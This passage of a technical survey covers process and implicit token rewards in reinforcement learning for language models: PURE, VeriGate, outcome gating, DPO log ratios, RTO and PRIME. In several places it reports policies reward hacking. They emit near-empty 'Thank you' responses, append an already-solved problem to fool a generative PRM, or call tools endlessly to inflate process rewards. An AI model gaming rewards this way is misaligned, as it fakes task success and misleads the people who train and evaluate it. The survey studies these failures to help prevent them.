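$$r_k = p_k - p_{k+1} \;\text{ for } k < K-1, \qquad r_{K-1} = p_{K-1}, \qquad r_K = 0$$

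Delta's rewards from step $k$ onwards add up to $p_k$, however many steps follow. Delta resembles the potential-based rewards described earlier but takes the difference in the opposite direction. A step's total credit therefore depends on its own score, which it would not with a potential, so the PRM still influences which steps the policy prefers. Delta also gives a non-final step a bonus of $p_k$ that the final step doesn't get, which slightly favors writing one more step over finishing. Applying Clip first removes that incentive by making every score zero or negative.

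| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90 |
| Right-or-wrong reward only | 30.58 |
| With raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 |
| With normalized step scores, after two epochs | 29.66 |
| With normalized step scores, after five epochs | 12.36 |
| With Clip | 30.30 |
| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44 |

Both fixes prevented the collapse, but the best combination beat the verifier alone by only 0.86 points, or about 43 of MATH's 5,000 test problems. That gap would be less than one standard error if the two runs had been tested on separate samples. Better evidence for a benefit comes from the six models Gao and colleagues trained. The combination improved all six on every measure, except for one model's accuracy without random sampling.

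### DeepSeek's verdict

DeepSeek abandoned PRMs early in its work on DeepSeek-R1. As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts, the model's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives several reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs a retraining pipeline. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for accuracy and format instead.

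The problem isn't specific to step scores. The company also met it with a learned reward model for helpfulness, where the policy's scores could rise while its performance on complex reasoning fell. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), finds that PRMs often beat outcome reward models at selecting among finished answers, but that their advantage is less clear in online reinforcement learning. Still, reward hacking isn't inevitable. Policies trained against frozen process advantage verifiers improved, and some of the later runs described below finished without signs of hacking.

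### PURE: credit from the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argued that the main problem was adding up the scores. They trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. When each step received the sum of its own and all later scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Training also collapsed when a verifier graded a tenth of the problems.

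Their method, PURE, uses *min-form* credit. If step $w$ has the lowest score in an $n$-step solution, the return of step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

The invented scores below show the difference. Steps 1 and 2 only plan the solution, step 3 contains an error, and step 4 follows from it.

| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Min-form credit |
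|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sum strongly rewards planning and penalizes the attempt to solve the problem, so the policy learns to plan and never solve. Min-form credit treats the failed solution more as a verifier would and also stays within the range of a single score. In practice, PURE weights each score so that the lowest dominates, then adds the results as usual:

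$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

Here $\tau = 0.1$ controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Verifier only | PRM only | PRM, with a verifier on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
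| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The runs with a PRM needed about 30 percent as many updates as the verifier-only runs to reach the same accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH. Their lead of 53.3 over 48.3 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because nine extra right answers on one 40-problem competition, AMC 2023, account for 4.5 of the 5 points.

The scores also come from each run's best saved checkpoint, which matters because every PRM-only run eventually hacked the reward (at update 270 for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model). The policy then wrote "Thank you" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so a step's score cannot reflect whether anything follows it, and min-form credit does not prevent this hack when the only step scores well. The Qwen PRM's collapse in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments followed the same pattern.

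### Mixing in verified outcomes

Verified rewards on a tenth of the problems kept PURE's runs stable, but this did not hold with another PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues repeated the set-up using PURE's code, three random seeds per configuration and PRMs based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a PRM trained on human labels, all three policies ended up producing near-empty responses, with or without the verified rewards. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began reward hacking earlier when the reward included verified outcomes.

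The PRM trained without labels did better. Both mathematics models trained against it to the end with no sign of hacking, and the smaller one scored about 4 points higher on average than when trained with a verifier's reward. But with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, hacking began after about 100 updates, with the policy writing one correct opening step and then stopping.

Gadetsky and colleagues then tested whether this difference came from the labels or from the training method. They used ordinary supervised learning to train another PRM on labels generated by their unsupervised PRM. The near-empty responses disappeared, and the policy instead wrote the whole solution as one long step. This supports the view that the form of hacking depends mainly on the labels.

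Training can still go wrong when the outcome of every problem is verified. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained on an outcome reward plus a process reward with a fixed weight. After update 30, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence without producing a result, and 44.1 percent of its attempts were cut off, compared with 0.3 percent when it trained on outcomes alone. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The agent then roughly matched outcome-only training on three task types and gained 0.141 on a fourth, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training.

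### Paying for steps only when the outcome is right

A stricter remedy pays the process reward only if the response succeeds. *H²R* (2026), which trains models on mathematics with hints, uses this reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R\,\Big(0.6 + 0.4\,\min\big(1,\tfrac{p}{4}\big)\Big)$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the process score. A wrong answer gets zero reward whatever its process score, while a right one gets at least 0.6. Accuracy was 45.65 percent with this gate, 41.30 with a softer one and 39.13 with none. The share of wrong responses with a high process score was 0, 18.7 and 34.2 percent, respectively. These accuracies match 21, 19 and 18 right answers out of 46, so the test set may be small.

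Two papers apply the same idea to code. *ReCode* (2025) rewards good reasoning only if the program works. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives process rewards only when the prediction is correct and the test exposes the bug, and reports that giving them more widely did not reliably improve results.

*What Broke & Why* reports that gating stopped reward hacking in its own training runs, but warns that the policy learns nothing if almost no responses pass the gate. It recommends doing supervised training first, giving partial credit, or using easier problems.

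When every response in a group is correct, the gate also leaves the PRM score as the only source of differences in reward. Standard GRPO normalizes rewards within the group, so even tiny differences in process score produce large advantages. If three correct responses earn 0.90 and a fourth earns 0.92, the fourth gets the same advantage as a single correct response among three wrong ones. The policy could still learn to pad or embellish correct solutions to raise their process scores.

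### Using the PRM only when every answer fails

VeriGate applies the opposite rule. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are wrong, it credits each step with the sum of the PRM scores for that step and all later steps, normalized across the group. The table shows accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks after training on MATH with the Qwen PRM.

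| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| PRM only, product of step scores | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| PRM only, VeriGate's step credit | 21.7 | |
| Verifier, with the product when all answers fail | 26.7 | |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

Limiting when the PRM applied made the largest difference, raising the product reward from 10.0 to 26.7. PRM-only training badly damaged the small policy but lowered the larger one's score by only about a point. The collapse that Tiwari and colleagues saw in the same 1.5-billion-parameter model may therefore not be typical of stronger policies. VeriGate's gain over the verifier was 3.0 points for the small model, and about two thirds of it came from one benchmark, AMC.

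Agrawal and colleagues prove that their normalization cancels any shift or rescaling applied equally to all the step credits for a prompt. Padding one response changes those credits unequally, so the proof doesn't cover it. The main protection against padding is that the verifier takes over as soon as one response succeeds.

They also scored the policies' responses with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd's. Responses from the policy trained on the product alone averaged 0.508 under the Qwen PRM but only 0.033 under Math-Shepherd's. Responses from VeriGate's policy averaged 0.201 under the Qwen PRM and 0.142 under Math-Shepherd's. A large gap between two PRMs' scores is a useful warning of reward hacking, but a high score from the second PRM doesn't establish success. Both policies got under 2 percent of the answers right in this test.

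### Score differences for coding agents

*SWE-MILE* (2026) uses differences between successive scores to train coding agents. Inspecting the same file again brings no reward, and the penalty for breaking working code equals the reward for repairing it later. For tasks that build a whole repository, it also clips large changes in test results, with different limits for increases and decreases. This limits the effect of a single step, but gains and losses no longer cancel exactly.

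### Replacing or refreshing the PRM

Cheng and colleagues hoped that *generative* PRMs, which write out a judgment, would recognize empty or repetitive responses. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that a policy could exploit such models in another way. After failing the given problem, the policy appended a different problem that was already solved, and the PRM gave the whole response full marks. With some of the PRMs, this took only 50 to 100 updates, and accuracy on the test benchmarks dropped to near zero. Strict format rules that required exactly one answer and nothing after it fixed the problem. With those rules, training with one of the PRMs produced a better policy than training with a verifier.

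Retraining the PRM on the policy's latest responses could correct errors the policy has begun to exploit. Cheng and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. Retraining would need new step labels throughout the run, whereas an implicit PRM can learn from the verifier's grades alone. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

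## Token rewards from a preference-trained model's log ratios: DPO and Reinforced Token Optimization

Implicit token rewards come from preference training, in which a model learns from annotators' choices of the better of two responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which a Stanford group introduced in 2023, trains a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. Its derivation shows that the trained model still defines a reward, which splits into one term per token.

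### Solving for the reward

Preference training usually maximizes a reward $r(x,y)$ for the whole response, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ. Here it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, set out the standard solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

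$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Solving its definition for the reward gives

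$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Suppose the reference model gives one response a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. The scaled log ratios are −0.41 and +0.59, which differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do. Each is below its reward by $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is 0.41 here.

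For real text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. DPO only ever compares two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need $Z(x)$. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response $y^w$ to $y^l$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big)$. The two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel in the subtraction, which leaves a loss that depends only on the model being trained:

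$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the ordinary loss for a reward model, with a log ratio in place of the score. The implicit PRMs introduced in the first section use the same log ratio but train it on right-or-wrong labels.

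### What the log ratio of one token means

The derivation so far treats a response as a single decision. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat it token by token. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that any policy can earn from prefix $s$ onwards, counting both rewards and the drift penalty. Choosing the next token is then the same problem as before, with the token's reward plus the value of the next prefix in place of $r$. Taking logs of the solution gives

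$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the advantage under the optimal KL-regularized policy rather than the current one. It also equals the true reward plus the change in a potential, a form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the value after the end of a response is zero, the log ratios sum to the response's reward minus $V^*(x)$, so padding adds no reward.

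The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a response's reward equal to the sum of its token rewards. It also assumes that both responses in a pair are complete and start from the same prompt, and that appending a token always gives one known prefix, which is no longer true if a search engine inserts text into the response.

The most demanding assumption is that DPO has found $\pi^*$. If the trained model had the right total reward for every possible response, it would also have the right probability for every response. Those probabilities determine each next-token distribution, and so each token's reward. But the training data contain only a few responses per prompt, and many ways of dividing credit among tokens fit them equally well. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that how close the learned advantages come to the true ones depends on the data.

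Rafailov and colleagues illustrate how credit is divided among tokens with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed a salary of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The altered words stood out in the log ratios of a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model, while the other tokens' rewards stayed about the same. This is encouraging, but the example is hand-made, and they call for a larger study.

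The sign of a log ratio can mislead. Averaged over tokens sampled from the reference model, it is never positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\phi\big)$$

Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. The log ratios of those responses then tend to fall below zero during DPO training, even as the gap between preferred and rejected responses grows. The token rewards for a good response can therefore add up to a negative number.

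Rafailov and colleagues also searched for summaries with high probability under the DPO model. Keeping five candidates at each step raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percent. With more candidates, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which they interpret as over-optimization of the learned reward. The cancellation that rules out padding holds for exact log ratios, but a trained model's errors can still favor longer summaries.

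### How this differs from a value head

If only the final outcome earns a reward, $V^*$ has a simple form:

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{R/\beta}\mid s\right]$$

This is close to the reference model's average outcome when $\beta$ is large, and to the best outcome the reference model could reach when $\beta$ is small. The table applies it to the four-step example from the first section, assuming the success probabilities there are the reference model's.

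| Step | Advantage under the policy itself | Scaled log ratio, β = 1 | Scaled log ratio, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct expansion | +0.25 | +0.21 | +0.02 |
| 2, sign error | −0.625 | −0.63 | −0.09 |
| 3, false check | +0.125 | +0.16 | +0.03 |
| 4, wrong answer | −0.25 | −0.36 | −0.93 |

At $\beta = 1$, the log ratios resemble the ordinary advantages. At $\beta = 0.05$, the sign error is penalized only slightly, because the optimal policy can move far enough from the reference model to recover from it almost every time. Nearly all of the penalty falls on the final answer, after which the policy can't recover.

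For right-or-wrong rewards, $V^*$ always rises with the reference model's chance of success, so it ranks next tokens by that chance. A value head ranks them by the current policy's chance of success, which may be quite different late in training. With graded rewards, the two rankings can differ even when the current policy is the same as the reference model. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.6, while another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. A value head should rank the first token higher, with values of 0.6 and 0.5, but at $\beta = 0.1$, $V^*$ is 0.6 after the first token and 0.93 after the second.

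The log ratio also gives only the change in value, while a value head predicts the value itself. Adding up the log ratios from the start of the response gives $V^*(s_t) - V^*(x)$, which leaves out how hard the prompt is.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, combine the two into one estimate of the return after a given token:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V_\theta(s)$$

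The numerator here is the policy being trained. The log ratio starts at zero, so the estimate at first comes entirely from the value head. Training then fits the sum of the log ratio and the value head's output to observed returns by squared error, and raising the estimate for a token makes the policy more likely to choose it. Brown and colleagues prove that these updates match those of a modified version of PPO. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models on summarization and dialogue, the method optimized the reward about as well as PPO, and a judge model preferred its responses.

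### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong and colleagues use the log ratios as rewards for another policy. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), has two stages. DPO first trains a model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ on preference pairs. PPO then trains a new policy, starting again from the reference model, with this reward for each token:

$$r_t = \beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} + \mathbb{1}[t=T]\,\beta_3\,r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)$$

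Reinforced Token Optimization's reward combines the implicit reward from the frozen DPO model (coefficient 0.05), the usual drift penalty (0.01), and an ordinary reward model's score for the whole response (1). That score keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

The size of $\beta_1$ relative to $\beta_2$ suggests why this safeguard is useful. Without the score for the whole response, the best policy would be proportional to

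$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}$$

With equal coefficients, PPO would reproduce the DPO model. If their ratio is 5, a response that DPO made twice as likely gets a weight of 32 instead of 2, so the policy amplifies whatever DPO learned, including its mistakes.

RTO keeps PPO's critic, so the implicit reward supplements the value head, but the critic can be smaller. The policy and the DPO model have 8 billion parameters, while RTO initializes the critic from a 1-billion-parameter reward model. The PPO baseline uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model and critic.

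Zhong and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs for general chat. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a judge model compares its answers with another model's. The scores below are win rates in percent. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers, and the Arena-Hard scores are adjusted for style. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

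| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, token rewards paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, token rewards paid at the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| PPO with the log ratios as shaping only | 27.5 | 19.2 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, and it matched PPO's AlpacaEval 2 score with about an eighth of the data. Giving the same token rewards at the end of the response removed most of the gain on one benchmark and all of it on the other, so the gain depended largely on the timing of the rewards.

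The last row supports this. In that run, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the sum of the DPO rewards from the final token's reward, so apart from the drift penalty, each response's total reward equaled the reward model's score. This is potential-based shaping. The potential is the running sum of the log ratios, and it returns to zero at the end. The run scored about as well as RTO, so the DPO model seems to help mainly by providing information earlier, while its total reward for the whole response seems to add little.

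Shaping of this kind cannot change which policy is best, but it does change PPO's estimates. Write $\Phi$ for the running sum. PPO's surprise at each token becomes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \big[\Phi(s_{t+1})+\hat V(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[\Phi(s_t)+\hat V(s_t)\big]$$

where $r_t$ now excludes the shaping reward. PPO behaves as if its value estimate were $\Phi + \hat V$, so the log ratios provide a first guess and the critic has to learn only the correction. TPPO's value head, which also adds up one output per token, has a similar structure, but it learns from the current policy's outcomes.

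A good first guess matters most when the critic is poor, and the PPO baseline's critic may well have been poor. The baseline initialized its critic from a reward model and used $\lambda = 0.95$, the combination that collapsed in the VC-PPO experiments, and Zhong and colleagues list no value pretraining. Their responses had at most 1,024 tokens, so any damage was probably smaller than on long mathematical solutions, but a better-prepared critic might narrow RTO's lead. A PPO run with the 1-billion-parameter reward model would also have made the comparison cleaner, since PPO's benchmark scores come from the 8-billion-parameter one.

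On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 chose RTO's summaries over PPO's in 67 percent of comparisons and over DPO's in 61 percent. Each figure comes from 100 comparisons, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points.

Zhong and colleagues also argue for token rewards on theoretical grounds. Suppose each token's reward is its log-probability under an ideal model, and the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, where $A$ is the vocabulary size. A learner that gets only a total reward for each response may have to try all $A^H$ responses of length $H$. With token rewards, they calculate that it needs at most $A^{\xi+1}$ tries. The printed bound leaves out a factor of up to $H$, because the learner can choose a wrong token at any position. With two possible tokens, 20 positions and a best response of probability one half, it may need about 20 tries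 instead of the 4 in the bound, which is still far fewer than the million or so possible responses. But the argument assumes perfect token rewards, which already show at each token where the best response lies. Rewards from a trained DPO model can be wrong, especially on text unlike its training data.

### How well log ratios judge unfamiliar responses

RTO freezes the DPO model, so the model has to score whatever the policy learns to write. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's log ratios with ordinary reward models. They trained both kinds on the same preference pairs, using three language models and three datasets, and counted how often each gave the preferred response the higher score. Averaged over the nine combinations, the accuracies in percent were:

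| | Held-out pairs from the training dataset | Pairs from five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DPO log ratio | 76.7 | 63.5 |
| Explicit reward model | 76.6 | 66.3 |

The explicit reward model scored higher on the other datasets in all nine combinations, including three where it had scored 2 to 4 points lower on the training dataset. It also did better in controlled tests that changed only the prompts or only the responses.

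Log ratios still did better on some individual datasets. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, they scored about one percentage point higher than the explicit model on two of the five other datasets. On a set of reasoning problems, they scored 73.6 percent, compared with 62.0 for the explicit model. When the training data came from UltraFeedback, the explicit model did better on those problems, scoring 83.0 percent compared with 71.7 for the log ratios.

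Lin and colleagues then tested the effect on training. In *iterative DPO*, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on that pair. The starting policy won 10.1 percent of comparisons against GPT-4. Two rounds with the explicit reward model raised the win rate to 13.9 percent, while two rounds with the DPO log ratio raised it to only 11.1 percent.

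### Why wording affects log ratios more

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of this gap. An explicit reward model applies a linear head to the *hidden state*, the vector a language model computes from the text so far. An implicit reward model uses the probabilities the same language model gives to the tokens. The two can be trained from the same starting weights with the same data and loss.

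Razin and colleagues rule out one suspected cause by proving that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to generate them. To score correct responses higher by a margin $\delta$, the model needs to raise their probability by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so very unlikely responses can remain very unlikely. They confirmed this on the task of finding a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. A 1-billion-parameter implicit model recognized valid routes 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for an explicit one, but generated no valid routes.

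Their own explanation comes from following one training update. To keep the mathematics manageable, they hold the hidden states fixed and train only the last layer. Write $h$ for the hidden state after a complete response, with $h^w$ and $h^l$ for the preferred and rejected responses in the training pair. The update changes the explicit model's reward for some other response by

$$\Delta r \;\propto\; \big\langle h,\; h^w - h^l\big\rangle$$

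The reward rises if the response's hidden state is more similar to the preferred response's than to the rejected response's. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response should also receive a higher reward, even if the two share no words.

The last layer of an implicit model stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. When each response is a single token, the normalizing constant cancels from the DPO loss, so the update changes only the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. Two tokens that never appear in training keep their original vectors, and the difference between their rewards stays at zero. The model's accuracy on such pairs stays at exactly 50 percent throughout training. An explicit model can rank the same pairs correctly if the hidden states separate them well.

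For longer responses, the update compares every token $a$ of the new response with every token $b$ of the training responses. The similarity between their prefixes' hidden states gets the coefficient

$$\rho(a,b) = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a\mid s_b) - \pi(b\mid s_a) + \sum_v \pi(v\mid s_a)\,\pi(v\mid s_b)$$

where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the prefixes before the two tokens. Pairs with the preferred response count positively and pairs with the rejected response negatively. The coefficient is positive if the tokens are the same, but it can be negative if they are different words that would each fit in the other's place. Suppose the prefixes are identical and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "certainly" 0.3 and "no" 0.1. The coefficient between "certainly" and "yes" is then −0.44, so making "yes" the preferred answer pushes the reward for "certainly" down.

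Razin and colleagues produced this failure in a controlled experiment. They trained four small language models on statements, each paired with one answer that agrees and one that disagrees, and the agreeing answer was always preferred. Both the explicit and the implicit reward models ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers substituted answers with the same meaning, such as "certainly" for "yes", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 percent correctly. That is far worse than guessing, so training had reversed their ranking of the paraphrases. Every weight was trainable, which suggests that the explanation doesn't depend on fixed hidden states.

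They also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data. For models trained on chat, the reworded tests used responses paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For models trained on mathematics, the reworded test was another set of mathematics problems, and the new subjects were chat and code.

| Training data and test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
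|---|---|---|
| Chat, same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat, reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat, new subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics, same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics, reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics, new subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse on reworded responses, as the theory predicts, but they did better than the explicit models when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Most of that advantage came from one mathematics test, where they scored 73.7 percent and the explicit models scored 51.3 percent. The two were level on another mathematics test. Razin and colleagues do not establish the reason for the advantage. Lin and colleagues' results tend to favor the explicit models, probably because most of their datasets contain chat, answers to questions or summaries, so the subjects change less than the wording does.

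Explicit models also score preferred and rejected responses further apart, relative to the overall spread of their scores. After chat training, the average gap on familiar data was 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for implicit models. Larger gaps make it easier for a policy gradient to find an improvement, so the two kinds of reward can perform differently in training even when they rank responses equally well.

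Rewording is the more worrying change for RTO, because PPO steadily shifts how the policy phrases its answers. The shaping-only version should be safer than full RTO, since errors in its log ratios cannot change which policy is best, and the critic can learn to correct them. PRIME, covered in the next section, instead retrains its log-ratio model as the policy changes.

### What this suggests about value heads

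A value head also takes the hidden state as input, so it may share the explicit reward model's robustness to paraphrase. If two prefixes make the same argument in different words and have similar hidden states, training on an outcome that follows one should move the predictions for both in the same direction. This is an inference from Razin and colleagues' results, which come from models that were trained on preference pairs and scored complete responses. A value head scores every prefix and learns from noisy outcomes that shift as the policy improves.

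The variant they tested that most resembles a value head addresses one of these differences. It applies the linear head to the average of the hidden states at all response positions, instead of only to the hidden state at the last position. Its results followed the same pattern as the standard explicit model's, so reading intermediate hidden states did not by itself cause the implicit model's weakness.

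A value head that is robust to wording could also miss small errors. A sign error changes a single token, and the hidden states with and without the error may be too similar for a linear head to separate. That would fit the trouble value heads had in judging changes between steps. A log ratio gives the wrong sign its own reward, but that reward is useful only if training has taught the model that the sign is wrong. To test the robustness directly, one could reword a prefix without changing its mathematics, sample continuations from both versions, and compare the value head's two predictions. Changing one sign instead would test whether the head misses small errors.

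## PRIME: a log-ratio reward model updated during training and compared with a value head

Unlike RTO, PRIME retrains its log-ratio model at every update, using the grades the verifier already gives the policy's responses. The model is an implicit PRM of the kind Yuan and colleagues introduced.

### What the log ratio of a prefix measures

Adding up the implicit token rewards from the start of a response gives a score for the prefix:

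$$v_\phi(s_t) = \sum_{i<t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}$$

For a complete response $y$, this sum is the model's final score, $r_\phi(x,y)$. Yuan and colleagues prove that the score of a prefix is an *exponential average* of the final scores that the reference model's continuations would get:

$$v_\phi(s_t) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\mid s_t\big]$$

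Their proof works backwards from the last token, but there is a shorter one. For any response that continues $s_t$, the quantity $e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response. It factors into a ratio for the prefix, $e^{v_\phi(s_t)/\beta}$, and a ratio for the continuation. Averaging over the reference model's continuations gives

$$e^{v_\phi(s_t)/\beta}\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s_t)\,\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s_t)} = e^{v_\phi(s_t)/\beta}\sum_y \pi_\phi(y\mid s_t) = e^{v_\phi(s_t)/\beta}$$

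because the trained model's probabilities sum to 1.

A two-token response is enough to check this. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each at both positions. The trained model gives A a probability of 0.6 at the first position and, after an A, 0.8 at the second.

| Response | Trained model | Reference model | Ratio | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
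| A, A | 0.48 | 0.25 | 1.92 | 0.652 |
| A, B | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.734 |

The score after the first A is $\ln(0.6/0.5) = \ln 1.2 = 0.182$. The two ratios in the table average 1.2, so the identity also gives $\ln 1.2$. This score lies between the plain average of the two final scores, −0.041, and their maximum, 0.652.

The prefix score always lies in that range. For given final scores, a smaller $\beta$ moves it towards the maximum, just as it moves $V^*$. PRIME uses $\beta = 0.05$, which gives a continuation that scores 0.1 higher than another about seven times the weight, so the best continuations mostly determine the prefix score.

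The proof uses only the fact that probabilities sum to 1, so the identity holds for any two language models with the same vocabulary, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. The identity relates a prefix's score to the model's own final scores. It would hold even for a model trained to prefer wrong answers, so it doesn't guarantee that the score reflects the true chance of success.

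Yuan and colleagues argue that the prefix score may be more accurate than rollout labels because it lies between the average that soft labels estimate and the maximum that hard labels estimate. But their bounds use the average and maximum of the model's own final scores, not of verified outcomes, so the bounds are wrong if those scores are wrong. Even if the final scores are accurate on the training responses, the token scores may be only weakly determined.

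### Every prompt starts at zero

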